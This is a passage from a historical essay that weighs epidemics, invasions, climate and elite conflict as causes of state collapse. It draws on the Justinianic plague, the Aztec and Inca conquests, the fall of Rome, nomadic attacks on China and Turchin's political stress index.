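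This is good evidence against a uniform loss of half the population, but weaker evidence against a loss of, say, 15 or 20 per cent. The number of surviving papyri depends on how much officials wrote and on what later happened to the rubbish heaps. Mints can strike as many coins for a smaller population. Layers of lake mud can usually be dated only to within decades, so a short dip in farming might not show up. Survivors might also have kept most of the good land under crops.

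*The Justinianic Plague: an interdisciplinary review* (2019) cites a study of a small set of dated Greek epitaphs from Palestine and Arabia between 300 and 699. Sixteen of them date from 541, twice as many as from any other year. This is consistent with a severe local outbreak, though historians cannot calculate a death rate from sixteen gravestones.

### Sarris's reply

Peter Sarris, a historian at Cambridge, answered the sceptics in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). According to a University of Cambridge summary, he objects to judging the plague's importance by the number of words written about it. Procopius interrupted his military history to give a harrowing account of the plague in Constantinople. Sarris thinks that choice reveals more than the length of the passage, since people writing other kinds of text had other subjects.

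Sarris relies more on the content of the laws and the weight of the coins than on their numbers. In March 542, Justinian issued a law to support the bankers, which referred to an "encircling presence of death" that had spread to every region. In 544 he tried to control prices and wages, complaining that the plague should have made workers better people but that they had "turned to avarice". The government also issued lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since the currency began in the fourth century, and cut the weight of Constantinople's copper coins. From 546 until Justinian's death in 565, it made far fewer laws.

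The wage law is the most useful of these, because it connects the plague to labour shortages, as the general account predicts. An emperor would have had little reason to control wages if the disease had been as mild as ordinary influenza. However, the law does not show how far the shortage extended beyond the capital. The coins are harder to interpret, since Justinian was also paying for wars in Italy and against Persia. The drop in legislation could also be due to the death of Tribonian, his chief legal minister, around 542.

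Sarris and the sceptics disagree less about the plague's effect on the state. He thinks it worsened the empire's existing financial and administrative problems, but he stresses that the government's response was rational and well targeted. He warns against judging a pandemic's importance by whether a society collapsed. The eastern empire survived, so even if the high estimates are right, this plague was not enough by itself to end it.

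### What ancient DNA can show

Plague leaves no marks on bones, but its bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, can leave DNA in the blood vessels of the teeth. Before 2025, geneticists had found this DNA in sixth-century graves in Germany, Spain, France and England. One site was Edix Hill, a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire, so the disease was not confined to Mediterranean ports. Nobody had yet recovered the DNA from the eastern Mediterranean, where the written accounts place the start of the outbreak.

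A mass grave in the storage chambers of a disused racetrack in Jerash, a city in what is now Jordan, held around 230 people. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) reports plague DNA in eight teeth from five of the dead. The genomes differed by no more than about one letter in a million, compared with more than 30 in a million for related strains from elsewhere. The team concluded that a single strain had spread quickly through the city. Plague bacteria mutate slowly, though, so genomes this similar could come from an outbreak lasting days or several years. The way people piled up the bodies is stronger evidence that the disease spread quickly.

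In a follow-up study in 2026, chemical traces in the victims' teeth indicated that they had grown up in different places, with different food and water. The Independent's *Human remains from ancient mass grave reveal how people responded* puts the number buried at about 1.5 per cent of the city's peak population of 15,000. Karen Hendrix, an archaeologist on the team, says in KIOS's *Unlocking the secrets of an ancient plague* (2026) that the population had fallen to about 10,000 by the time of the burial, which would make it 2.3 per cent. Either figure is a minimum for the outbreak's death toll, since there may have been other graves.

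Adapa and colleagues date the grave to between about 550 and 660, and Hendrix puts this outbreak around 650. Arab forces took Jerash in about 635. If Hendrix is right, these people died after the empire had lost the city, so their deaths cannot help to explain the loss.

Researchers can use a pathogen's genome to identify a disease, show how strains are related and suggest where they came from, but not to calculate a death toll, which depends on how many people caught the disease and how deadly it was. KIOS reports that untreated plague kills 60 to 100 per cent of those infected. To kill half of a population, it would have to infect 50 to 83 per cent of people. If it infected only 5 per cent, it would kill 3 to 5 per cent. The plague DNA in victims' teeth could be the same in both cases.

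The bacterium's genes also do not explain why some outbreaks were so much worse than others. According to *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, bacteria from people who died in London in 1348–1350 differ by only a few mutations from strains circulating today. Differences in living conditions, fleas and other carriers, and people's resistance probably matter more.

### Smallpox and the fall of the Aztec Empire

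In the Americas, new diseases arrived along with an invading army. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 and entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, that November. The Aztecs drove his men out in June 1520. By then, a second Spanish expedition had brought smallpox to the coast, and the disease struck the capital that autumn. It killed Cuitláhuac, the new ruler who had led the resistance, about 80 days into his reign. Cortés returned with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The city surrendered in August 1521 after a siege of nearly three months.

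The epidemic killed experienced Aztec leaders and many fighters just before the siege, but it did not end the empire by itself. The Aztecs chose another ruler, Cuauhtémoc, and went on fighting for months. Most of the Spaniards had probably caught smallpox as children and were immune, so the disease weakened the Aztecs far more than the Spaniards. This advantage was limited because the Tlaxcalans, who supplied most of Cortés's army, were dying of it too.

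The Aztec Empire might have survived without smallpox, since it had already expelled the Spaniards once. But its subjects were changing sides, and Spain could send more ships. The population losses are little help in judging whether smallpox was decisive, because two of the deadliest epidemics in central Mexico began in 1545 and 1576, long after the Aztec state had fallen.

States often survived epidemics when no invasion succeeded. The Itza Maya of northern Guatemala stayed independent until 1697, even though European diseases had been spreading through the region for more than 150 years.

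### The death of Huayna Capac

The Inca case depends more on a single death. In the usual account, smallpox travelled south ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the north of his empire between 1524 and 1528. His chosen heir, Ninan Cuyuchi, died at about the same time. Two other sons, Huáscar in Cusco and Atahualpa in Quito, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had only just won when Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured him at Cajamarca in November 1532.

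The civil war and its timing are well established. Pizarro's men arrived during its last stage, and many of Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed them as allies against Atahualpa. Huayna Capac's death from an illness is also fairly well established, because the main Spanish chroniclers agree on it.

It is much less certain that the illness was smallpox. The Incas had no written records that could settle the question, and the chroniclers wrote decades later from what people told them. In the 1550s, Pedro Cieza de León described a great epidemic of smallpox, but Juan de Betanzos, whose wife came from the Inca royal family, described a disease like scabies or leprosy. Smallpox could have spread overland from the Caribbean or Central America, but there is no record of its route. Spanish officials found Huayna Capac's mummy in 1559, but it later disappeared, so nobody can test it for the virus.

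Even if the epidemic was smallpox, it may only have brought the war forward. The Incas had no fixed rule that the eldest son should inherit, and earlier successions had led to plots and fighting. Huayna Capac would have died eventually, leaving several sons with claims to the throne. The best reason to think that disease made a difference is that his chosen heir died at the same time. An epidemic plausibly started the war, but the evidence does not establish that it did.

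### The Black Death as a test

The Black Death reached the Black Sea in 1346 and spread through Europe, the Middle East and North Africa by 1353. Adapa and colleagues cite an estimate that it killed about 65 per cent of Europeans, which is near the top of the range of estimates. Many historians prefer a figure between a third and a half. If mass death regularly ended states, many should have fallen in the following decades.

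| State | What happened by about 1400 | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|
| England | Kept its institutions and went on fighting France | No |
| France | Suffered defeats and revolts, then recovered much of its territory | No |
| Castile | A civil war brought in a new dynasty in 1369 | No |
| Venice | Remained a major naval power | No |
| Byzantine Empire | Continued to shrink, but lasted until 1453 | No |
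| Ottoman state | Expanded into the Balkans | No |
| Mamluk Sultanate (Egypt and Syria) | A new line of sultans took over in 1382 | No |
| Golden Horde (western steppe) | Went through two decades of civil war, then reunited around 1380 | No |
| Serbian Empire | Broke up after Emperor Dušan died in 1355 | Yes, by 1371 |
| Yuan dynasty (China) | Lost China to the Ming in 1368 | Yes |

The Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Persia, started to fall apart in 1335, when its ruler died without an heir. This was before the Black Death, so the plague did not cause its collapse.

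The table covers only major states, and some states end in any fifty-year period, but most of those listed survived death rates at least as high as the worst estimates for the Justinianic plague. One reason may be that the Black Death struck their rivals as well. England and France both lost taxpayers and soldiers, so neither could easily exploit the other's losses. The same plague would have been far more dangerous to a state whose enemies had escaped it.

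The fall of the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty that ruled China from 1271, is the most prominent imperial collapse that writers blame on the Black Death. Chinese records mention serious epidemics in the 1340s and 1350s, but they do not clearly describe the swellings typical of bubonic plague, and no ancient DNA from Yuan China has confirmed plague there. The nearest evidence is plague DNA from graves of 1338–1339 near Lake Issyk-Kul, in what is now Kyrgyzstan, outside the territory the Yuan governed.

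Population figures do not settle the matter either. The often-cited fall from more than 100 million people around 1200 to about 60 million in 1393 spans the Mongol conquest, and the Yuan census of 1290 had already counted only about 60 million.

The Yuan dynasty had other serious problems. The Yellow River flooded and changed course in 1344, the government printed too much paper money, and factions at court fought for control. In 1351 officials conscripted well over 100,000 labourers to repair the river, and the Red Turban rebellion broke out that year. Many of the recorded epidemics came later, in provinces where war and hunger were already spreading disease. Epidemics may well have deprived the Yuan of taxpayers and soldiers, but the claim that the Black Death brought the dynasty down rests mostly on the fact that the two happened at about the same time.

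## Invasion and conquest

An invading army can end a state more directly than a drought or an epidemic can, because it can seize the capital and the tax revenue. But invaders can wait for a civil war before they attack, so internal problems may contribute a good deal to a fall that appears to be caused by invasion.

The Western Roman Empire lost its territory piece by piece in the century after 376, and historians disagree about how much of the damage began inside it.

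### Heather's account of the fall of the west

Peter Heather, a historian at King's College London, argues that immigrants from beyond the frontier were the main cause of the Roman Empire's fall. He makes the case in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) and, more briefly, in an essay for History & Policy.

Heather's account begins with the Huns, nomads from the Eurasian steppe. By 376, he writes, disturbances linked to the Huns had undermined the Goths' control of their lands north of the Black Sea, and two Gothic groups came to the Danube to ask for asylum. Valens, the eastern Roman emperor, admitted one of them. Roman officials kept the refugees hungry and sold them food at extortionate prices, and the Goths rebelled. In 378, at Adrianople in what is now European Turkey, they killed Valens and perhaps two-thirds of his army. The Romans could not drive them out, and in 382 agreed to let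 them settle inside the empire.

More groups arrived between 405 and 408. One Gothic army invaded Italy and lost. Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine, plundered Gaul and moved on to Spain. In 410 Goths under Alaric sacked Rome. The Vandals and many of the Alans sailed to North Africa in 429, and in 439 they took Carthage, the centre of the west's richest remaining provinces.

By 440 the newcomers had merged into two large alliances, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in Africa. Heather thinks each combined three immigrant groups with more than 10,000 warriors apiece. They defeated the western armies, then ravaged or annexed the land whose taxes would have paid for replacement troops. Franks and Anglo-Saxons took over other provinces that the government could no longer defend. Landowners could not move their estates, so many came to terms with whichever king was nearest.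 In 476 Odoacer, a commander in what remained of the army in Italy, led a mutiny and deposed the last western emperor.

### Estimates of lost troops and taxes

The figures for the army come mainly from the *Notitia Dignitatum*, a Roman register of offices and regiments. Heather calculates from it that the western field army had about 160 regiments in 395 and lost 76 of them by about 420. On paper the army had grown to 181 regiments, but 62 of those were frontier garrisons that the government had reclassified as field regiments. Without them the total was 119, about a quarter fewer than in 395.

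Heather estimates the lost tax revenue from a law of 445 about two African provinces that the Vandals had occupied and then returned. The damage was so bad that the government cut the provinces' taxes to an eighth of the old level. He puts the loss at about 106,200 gold coins a year. An infantryman cost roughly 6 coins a year and a cavalryman 10.5, so the lost taxes would have paid for about 18,000 infantry or 10,000 cavalry. The provinces around Carthage, which the Vandals kept, were richer. Including those, Heather estimates that the west lost enough revenue to pay almost 40,000 infantry.

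In a law from about 444, the government admitted that ordinary taxes were not enough to feed and clothe its existing soldiers, let alone new recruits, and introduced a sales tax of about 4 per cent.

None of these numbers is precise. The register lists regiments, but nobody knows how many soldiers a typical one had, and clerks updated some parts of the register later than others. Modern estimates for the whole fourth-century Roman army run from about 300,000 men to more than 600,000. No budget survives for the western empire, so Africa's share of its revenue is a guess. The size of the invading groups is just as uncertain. A churchman writing in Africa half a century later reported that 80,000 people had crossed with the Vandals, including children, old people and slaves, which might mean 15,000 to 20,000 fighters. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that the west lost a large part of its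 army and then the means to replace it.

### Civil war and the open frontier

Gibbon blamed the empire's size and the effects of Christianity. More recent historians who favour internal causes mainly blame civil war.

In *How Rome Fell* (2009), Adrian Goldsworthy points out that after 217 the empire rarely went ten years without a civil war or an attempted usurpation. Emperors came to put their own survival first. They divided military commands so that no general could become too strong, and took troops from the frontier to fight rivals. In his view, this weakened the state over two centuries, until enemies no more dangerous than earlier ones could break it up.

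Guy Halsall's *Barbarian Migrations and the Roman West* (2007) argues that groups crossed the Rhine because Roman power there had already broken down. For much of the fourth century, emperors had governed from Trier, close to the Rhine, and their patronage tied the landowners of northern Gaul to the state. Western usurpers then marched armies out of Gaul against the emperor Theodosius, who defeated them in 388 and 394. Afterwards the court stayed in Italy and neglected the Rhine. The frontier kings lost the Roman support that had helped keep them in power, and their territories became unstable.

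The two sides also disagree about how strong the newcomers were. *The Barbarian Hordes That Never Were*, a review essay on one of Heather's later books, argues that archaeology since the Second World War has shown that no barbarian hordes were capable of destroying the empire. A force of 20,000 or 30,000 warriors was small compared with a Roman army of several hundred thousand, but most Roman soldiers were garrison troops spread along thousands of kilometres of frontier. A general who lost his field army could not quickly assemble another from them.

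Part of the argument depends on the year of the Rhine crossing. A chronicler dates it to 31 December 406. The army in Britain had apparently proclaimed a usurper earlier that year, which would put the revolt before the invasion. The historian Michael Kulikowski has proposed that the crossing took place on 31 December 405 instead. If so, the soldiers in Britain may have rebelled because the government had failed to deal with the invaders.

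Later events fit the internal account better. The western court spent much of the next seven years fighting usurpers in Gaul, Spain and Africa, while the Vandals and their allies moved about largely unopposed. In the late 420s, shortly before the Vandals landed in Africa, the government was at war with Boniface, its own commander there. Three years after the landing, Boniface took an army to Italy to fight Aetius, the other leading western general.

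Civil war alone does not explain when the western empire fell, because the west had survived worse civil wars. At Mursa in 351, two Roman armies inflicted enormous losses on each other, and the empire recovered. After 406, large hostile armies were living inside the frontier, so with each civil war the state lost land and tax revenue that it could not win back.

### Would a sound western empire have survived?

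The second of the two counterfactual questions set out earlier is easier to answer here. Without the immigrations, the Western Roman Empire would probably not have fallen within a generation.

Heather's essay reports that, outside northern Britain and north-eastern Gaul, the number of rural settlements in the Roman Empire peaked in the fourth century. The evidence comes from archaeologists who, from the 1970s, tested the older view that the late Roman economy was already failing. They collected Roman pottery that modern ploughs had brought to the surface, and because they could date many pots to within ten or twenty years, they could work out when people had lived at each site. Heather accepts that more farmers might have meant poorer farmers, and that the surveys provide no evidence of how heavily the state taxed them. Historians had based the older view on inflation, complaints about taxes,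 and a sudden drop in inscriptions to about a sixth of the earlier level. Heather attributes this drop to the central government's confiscation of the towns' funds, which led ambitious landowners to stop competing for local office and join the imperial service.

This is good evidence against economic collapse before the invasions. It does not rule out political decay, which does not show up in pottery remains, but the fourth-century state had survived usurpers for generations.

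It is harder to say whether a sound western empire would have survived the immigrations. Such an empire would have differed from the real one mainly in having no civil wars. It would still have had slow communications and a farming economy that could not produce much more revenue. Heather counts both as internal limits, but they were normal for any state of that size and time, so they are not decay.

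Events after 411 suggest that the western empire could deal with invaders more effectively when it was not divided by civil war. From that year the general Constantius defeated the usurpers and took control of the government. He then blockaded Alaric's Goths until hunger forced them to make peace, and sent them to fight in Spain, where by 418 they had destroyed one of the two Vandal groups and heavily defeated the Alans. After Constantius died in 421, his successors fought each other, and the remaining Vandals grew strong enough to take Africa. The historian Peter Heather believes that Rome could have dealt with each immigrant group if they had arrived separately. A western empire with one undisputed government might have dealt even with the groups that arrived together.

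Both sides cite the survival of the eastern half of the empire as evidence. Heather stresses that the east had the same institutions and lasted centuries longer, so they cannot have been fatal in themselves. But the east did not face the same danger after 378. Its richest provinces, Egypt, Syria and Asia Minor, lay across the sea from the Danube, behind Constantinople and its walls, and the invaders in the Balkans had no fleet to reach them. Persia, its most powerful neighbour, was at peace with it for most of the fifth century. The east could therefore afford to buy time. In the late 440s it agreed to pay Attila the Hun 2,100 pounds of gold a year. At 72 coins to the pound, that was about 151,000 coins, well above the yearly loss that Heather calculates for the two damaged African provinces.

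The east was also more stable. No usurper held the throne in Constantinople between 395 and 475. Because the east had both safer provinces and fewer civil wars, its survival is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The western Roman Empire probably fell because of the invasions and the civil wars together. The invasions are more likely to have started the process, since the west had survived long periods of civil war without them. The evidence does not rule out the view that the invasions were enough by themselves and that even Constantius could only have delayed the end.

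### How Rome strengthened its neighbours

In the first century, the peoples across the Rhine and Danube lived in many small groups, each able to field at most a few thousand warriors. By the third century, larger coalitions such as the Franks and Goths had replaced them. Heather argues that Rome did much to cause this change.

The many Roman soldiers stationed on the frontier bought food and leather from farmers on the other side, and traders bought amber and slaves. The government paid friendly kings annual subsidies, and raiders took what they could. Most of this wealth stayed close to the border, so groups from farther away armed themselves and fought for a place there. Heather thinks this is mainly why the Goths moved to the Danube in the third century. War leaders gained from the fighting, and the new Germanic words for authority in this period came from words for a war leader. Fear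 of Roman attacks gave small groups another reason to combine.

Archaeologists have found that, beyond the frontier, settlements grew in number and size during these centuries, farming became more intensive and differences in wealth widened. It is less clear how much of this growth Rome caused. Heather says only that contact with Rome created or sped up the changes.

He also suggests that if the Huns had arrived in the first or second century, they would have displaced groups too small to survive their first battle with a Roman army. Rome had no part in the Huns' arrival, but its policies were partly responsible for the size of the groups they pushed across the frontier.

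Decay lowers a state's resilience, *R*, but Rome's wealth and diplomacy increased the size of the shock, *S*. They could have done so even if the state had remained as strong as ever, because an empire can become less safe simply as its neighbours catch up.

Halsall also treats the attackers as partly a product of the empire, but for a different reason. Heather argues that Roman money made frontier kings dangerous, while Halsall argues that their rule became unstable when Roman support stopped. Both could be true at different times, but Heather's account implies that a careful emperor should have limited the subsidies, and Halsall's implies that he should have kept paying them.

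### Drought and attacks on China

If hungry neighbours attack because their pastures have dried up, the invasion may have little to do with the condition of the state under attack. China has the longest record for testing this idea. The economists Ying Bai and James Kung compared rainfall with nomadic attacks on Chinese farming regions over more than two thousand years.

In *Climate Shocks and Sino-nomadic Conflict*, Bai and Kung (2011) found that nomads attacked China more often in decades with more droughts and less often in decades with more Yellow River levee breaches. Their data cover about 206 decades, from 220 BCE to 1839 CE. Rain gauge readings don't exist for most of this period, so they used Chinese records of disasters. They measured dry conditions by the share of years in each decade with a recorded drought disaster, and wet conditions by the share of years with a levee breach.

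Government weakness is unlikely to explain the result for levees. Levees also break when a government neglects them, and such a government probably neglects its frontier as well. Attacks would then be more common in decades with many breaches, but the study found that they were less common.

The drought result has more than one possible explanation. Herders depended on grass for their animals, so a dry year could leave them desperate. But the disaster records come from China, and a drought there could also have emptied Chinese granaries and made the frontier easier to attack. Bai and Kung call their results "reduced-form", meaning that they measured the link between rainfall and attacks but not the steps in between. Temperature may also matter. Su et al. (2016), in *Climate change and Sino–nomadic wars from 206 BC to AD 906*, cite earlier research that found more conflict in both China and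 Europe during cold periods over the past thousand years.

The attackers' political organisation also affected how they responded to bad weather. *Climate Shocks, Political Institutions, and Nomadic Invasions in Early Modern East Asia* argues that centralised societies were more likely than decentralised ones to respond with organised plunder, because they could mobilise more resources for war. In milder years, their rulers could live on regular taxes and had less reason to attack.

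Nomads conquered China at least eight times between 221 BCE and 1911, though they attacked it far more often. *Climate Shocks, Dynastic Cycles, and Nomadic Conquests* (Chen, 2015) reports that the risk of conquest rose with drought and with the age of the Chinese dynasty relative to its nomadic rival.

The Northern Song dynasty illustrates the second finding. It shared borders and a climate with three northern powers. It withstood the Liao, which was older than the Song, and the Western Xia, which was 78 years younger. In 1127 it lost its capital to the Jin, which was 155 years younger than the Song and had been founded only twelve years earlier.

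Chen's explanation is that old dynasties had grown corrupt and inefficient. But the leader of a very young nomadic state has often just united the steppe, and such an enemy would be dangerous to a dynasty of any age. The age gap therefore reflects both the dynasty's weakness and the nomads' strength, and eight or so conquests are too few to separate the two effects with much confidence. The Song had also made their own position worse by helping the Jin destroy the Liao, the state that stood between the Song and the Jin.

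### Sound states and stronger enemies

In a 2014 article for HistoryNet, Jared Diamond divides states that fell after wars into two groups. Some were thriving until they met an enemy with more men or better weapons, and would probably have gone on thriving without the war. His examples include Carthage and the Achaemenid Persian Empire, which Alexander the Great conquered by 330 BCE. Others, such as the Khmer Empire, had held off enemies for centuries until internal problems made them too weak to continue. There is some evidence that Persia was sound, though Diamond does not give any.

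About ten years before Alexander invaded, the Persian king Artaxerxes III reconquered Egypt, which had been independent for some sixty years. A failing state would have struggled to do that. Ancient writers reported that Alexander found treasure worth 120,000 talents of silver, about 3,000 tonnes, at Persepolis alone. Even if they exaggerated, the Persians were not short of money. Darius III lost one large army to Alexander in 333 and raised another by 331. Most of his governors stayed loyal until after Alexander had defeated that army too.

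The Persian Empire's weak point was the succession to the throne. A court official named Bagoas reportedly poisoned Artaxerxes III in 338 BC and his successor in 336. Darius III, a more distant relative, then became king, two years before Alexander invaded. Egypt had rebelled again around this time, and its governor surrendered to Alexander in 332 without a fight.

Little evidence suggests that Persia would have fallen soon without Alexander. It had survived disputed successions and provincial revolts before, and no other enemy was close to conquering it. It is uncertain whether a more secure king would have beaten Alexander. Darius had enough soldiers and money, but he lost to a better army under an exceptional commander. Persia is thus a reasonable example of a functioning, if imperfect, state that fell to a stronger enemy. The conquest did less damage to society than to the dynasty, because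 Alexander kept much of the Persian system of provinces and taxes.

The Southern Song, who continued to rule southern China after 1127, are a similar case. The Mongols began attacking them in 1235 and did not finish the conquest until 1279. In the same century the Mongols destroyed the Jin, the Western Xia, the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia and Iran, and the Abbasid caliphate in Baghdad. These states differed greatly in age, size and internal condition, so decay cannot easily account for all of their defeats. The Song government did have serious problems, including rapid inflation of its paper money and forced land purchases in the 1260s that angered landowners. But it had taken on many of its debts to pay for the war, so the inflation was partly an effect of the Mongol attacks. The Song state also cannot have been very fragile when the war began, because it held out against the Mongols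 for 44 years.

### Counting how states ended

Counting how many states ended by conquest, coup or revolt seems an obvious way to compare outside and internal causes. Kemp's list of states does not yet provide such a count, but CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the list, has said it plans to record which endings were conquests.

Other datasets have codes for such events but count different things:

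- GGO's codebook for states records the grounds on which each one ended. A state that a foreign power took by conquest, as the Netherlands took Aceh in 1874, counts as an annexation. Colonisation has a separate code, and a question mark shows that the coder was unsure.
- Seshat, a databank of past societies, covers transfers of power from one ruler to the next, including the peaceful change from Hoover to Roosevelt in 1933. Its categories include military revolt, popular uprising, separatist rebellion and external invasion. As the coding scheme published by Seshat makes clear, researchers mark each one separately as present, absent or unknown, so a single transfer can involve both a revolt and an invasion.
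- Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, coded how more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories broke down between 1789 and 2016. Coups were among the two most common ways. The other was a change of regime that the existing rulers guided themselves.

The last of these gives real totals, but for regimes rather than states. A state can outlast many regimes, as France has since 1789, so counting regimes will make internal causes look more common than they are for the end of states. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that force ended most of the states that disappeared after 1816. States lying between two rival powers were especially at risk, more because of their location than because of decay.

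Even a complete table would not settle the question, because the event that ended an empire is often a poor guide to why it fell. In 476 the man who removed the last western emperor was an officer in the emperor's own army, so someone filling in the table could reasonably enter "military revolt". Heather would say that outsiders had already destroyed the state by then. Conversely, most lists record that the Manchus conquered Ming China in 1644, but Chinese rebels had taken Beijing and the emperor had hanged himself several weeks before the Manchus arrived.

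Attackers also prefer weak targets. Suppose a group of kingdoms spends a combined 500 years united and 500 years divided by civil strife. Neighbours attack in 2 per cent of the united years and 10 per cent of the divided years. They win one attack in ten against a united kingdom and four in ten against a divided one. That makes 10 attacks and 1 conquest in the united years, and 50 attacks and 20 conquests in the divided years. A dataset would record 21 states as ended by conquest and none by civil strife, although 20 of the 21 were divided when they fell.

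## Elite conflict and state finances

A divided kingdom is easier to conquer. The most developed explanation of how kingdoms become divided is structural-demographic theory, which the American sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in 1991. Peter Turchin, who began his career as a population biologist, later put it in mathematical form. According to the theory, popular hardship, competition among elites and weak state finances together produce political breakdown, and all three can result from a long period of peace.

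### From population growth to civil war

*Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin 2013) describes a loop that runs through the general population, the elites and the state, starting with population growth. When the number of workers grows faster than the demand for them, wages fall. Villagers who cannot find work move to the cities, where protests are easier to organise. A fast-growing population also contains many people in their twenties, the age group most easily drawn to radical movements.

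Cheap labour raises the incomes of landowners and employers, and some talented or lucky commoners make enough money to join them. The elite may enjoy a golden age for a generation or two while most people get poorer. But the number of people who want offices and army commands grows faster than the number of posts, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. The average elite income starts to fall, while rivals spend more on display, which raises the income a family needs to keep its status. The losers include younger sons of established families and newly educated people who cannot find a post. Some of them become what Turchin calls "counter-elites" and turn against the government.

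The government has more soldiers and officials to pay. Elites ask it for posts and pensions but resist taxes on their own wealth, and poor families have little left to tax. Goldstone also stressed inflation, because population growth pushed up food prices while many taxes remained fixed sums of money. A government that has run out of credit cannot buy off its rivals or pay the army it would need to defeat them. Elite factions can then recruit followers among the discontented.

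Civil war raises death rates and lowers birth rates, so labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. It also kills or ruins many of the competing elites. A new period of growth can then begin.

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a trigger releases it. Turchin's example of a trigger is the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit seller, which set off the Arab Spring. He thinks such events are very hard, perhaps impossible, to predict, but that researchers can measure the pressure beforehand. He adds that the pressure causes many of the triggers.

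### The political stress index

Goldstone proposed a single number for this pressure, and Turchin revised it. The political stress index, Ψ, is the product of mass mobilisation potential (MMP), elite mobilisation potential (EMP) and state fiscal distress (SFD):

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Factor | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| MMP | (1/*w*) × (*N*urb/*N*) × *A* | *w* is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, *N*urb/*N* is the share of the population living in cities, and *A* is the share aged 20 to 29 |
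| EMP | (1/*ε*) × *E*/(*sN*) | *ε* is the average elite income divided by GDP per head, *E* is the number of elites, and *sN* is the number of government posts |
| SFD | (*Y*/*G*) × *D* | *Y* is state debt, *G* is GDP, and *D* measures public distrust of the state |

Suppose that all three factors start at 1 and that the following changes take place over a generation:

- The relative wage falls by a fifth and the urban share of the population rises from 10 to 12 per cent, so MMP becomes 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.
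- Relative elite income falls by a tenth and the number of elites per post rises by 35 per cent, so EMP becomes about 1.11 × 1.35 = 1.5.
- Debt rises from 40 to 50 per cent of GDP and the share of people who distrust the state rises from 25 to 30 per cent, so SFD becomes 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.

None of these changes looks alarming by itself, but together they raise the index to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. In a second country, SFD jumps to 2.5 while the other two factors stay at 1. The total increase is the same, but the index reaches only 2.5.

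This difference comes entirely from multiplying the factors. If Turchin had added them, both countries would score 4.5. His assumption that they multiply is plausible, because peasants without elite leaders usually lose, ambitious nobles need followers, and a solvent government with a loyal army can often defeat both. But a high index before a revolution is not evidence for multiplying the factors over adding them, since an index that added them would probably have been high too.

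The index also has no absolute scale. Turchin uses it to compare a country with its own past, so a value of 3.4 is neither a probability of civil war nor a threshold for one.

### Early modern crises and secular cycles

Goldstone developed the theory from breakdowns in England, France, the Ottoman Empire and China. England's population roughly doubled between the 1520s and the 1640s, to about five million, and real wages fell. Admissions to Oxford and Cambridge peaked in the 1630s, when there were more graduates than suitable posts in the church and government. The Crown had sold much of its land, and its ordinary revenue had not kept up with prices. In 1640 Charles I had to ask a hostile Parliament for money to fight the Scots. Civil war broke out two years later. Ottoman provincial revolts around 1600 and the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 also followed long periods of population growth.

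The century after 1650 provides a better test than any single crisis. Population growth slowed or stopped in much of Europe, wages recovered, and states broke down less often. Growth then resumed, and revolutions followed in France in 1789 and across Europe in 1848. But James II of England lost his throne in 1688, during the quiet period, and Britain had no revolution after 1750 even though its population grew very fast.

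Goldstone attributed the growth in population largely to a fall in deaths from disease, which no government of the time controlled, so the internal process he described may have had an outside cause. His theory is about political breakdown, which a state often survives. Of the four states, only Ming China came to an end. England restored its monarchy after eleven years, France changed its regime, and the Ottoman dynasty ruled until 1922.

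In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov extended the analysis to eight cycles, two each in England, France, Rome and Russia. A secular cycle is a swing in population and political stability that lasts two to three centuries in farming societies. Turchin and Nefedov found more unrest while populations were falling than while they were growing. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would also appear if civil wars and the famines they caused had made populations fall.

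In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), James Bennett simulated the effect of the mechanism on a system of competing states. A small independent state that started with few people would take about 500 years to run out of positions for its elites. Successor states lasted only about 200 years, because they started with larger populations. Of the simulated states, 30 per cent collapsed from within and neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires collapsed from within, since few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

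Bennett built elite overproduction into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that elite overproduction destroyed real empires. But the result suggests how both sides of the wider dispute could be right, since conquest could have ended most states while internal conflict ended most of the very large ones.

### CrisisDB and the range of outcomes

In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) built CrisisDB to look beyond the usual few famous cases. The database uniformly describes 168 crises, from prehistory to the post-industrial age, including consequences such as wars and epidemics and any reforms that followed.

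The consequences of the crises varied greatly and did not correlate with one another, so the team concluded that there was no "typical" crisis. *Navigating polycrisis* had earlier scored the severity of 169 cases based on 13 possible outcomes. In some cases, uprisings, civil war and mass death occurred together and the state broke up. In others, the violence was aimed mainly at the ruling class. For a few, the surviving sources record none of the 13 outcomes.

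Mild cases were rare, however. SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* reports that the vast majority of more than 150 crises led to outcomes such as massive loss of life and the failure of critical institutions.

If outcomes are this hard to predict, structural pressures may help explain when a crisis comes but are of little use in predicting whether the state will survive it. CrisisDB includes only crises, so it also cannot show how often the same pressures built up without one.

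*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer et al., 2025) examines four crises in which reforms limited the damage: early Republican Rome, mid-nineteenth-century England and Russia, and the United States. Russia, for example, freed its serfs in 1861. Jenny Reddish, one of the researchers, told the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna that the people with the most power to make reforms are often least willing to do so when reform is most needed.

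All four states had also expanded their territory in the preceding decades, which gave them extra resources to pay for reforms and manage unrest. It is therefore unclear whether the same reforms would have worked in a state that could not expand. In Russia, the reforms may only have postponed the crisis, since revolutions followed in 1905 and 1917.

### Proxies, choice of cases and hindsight

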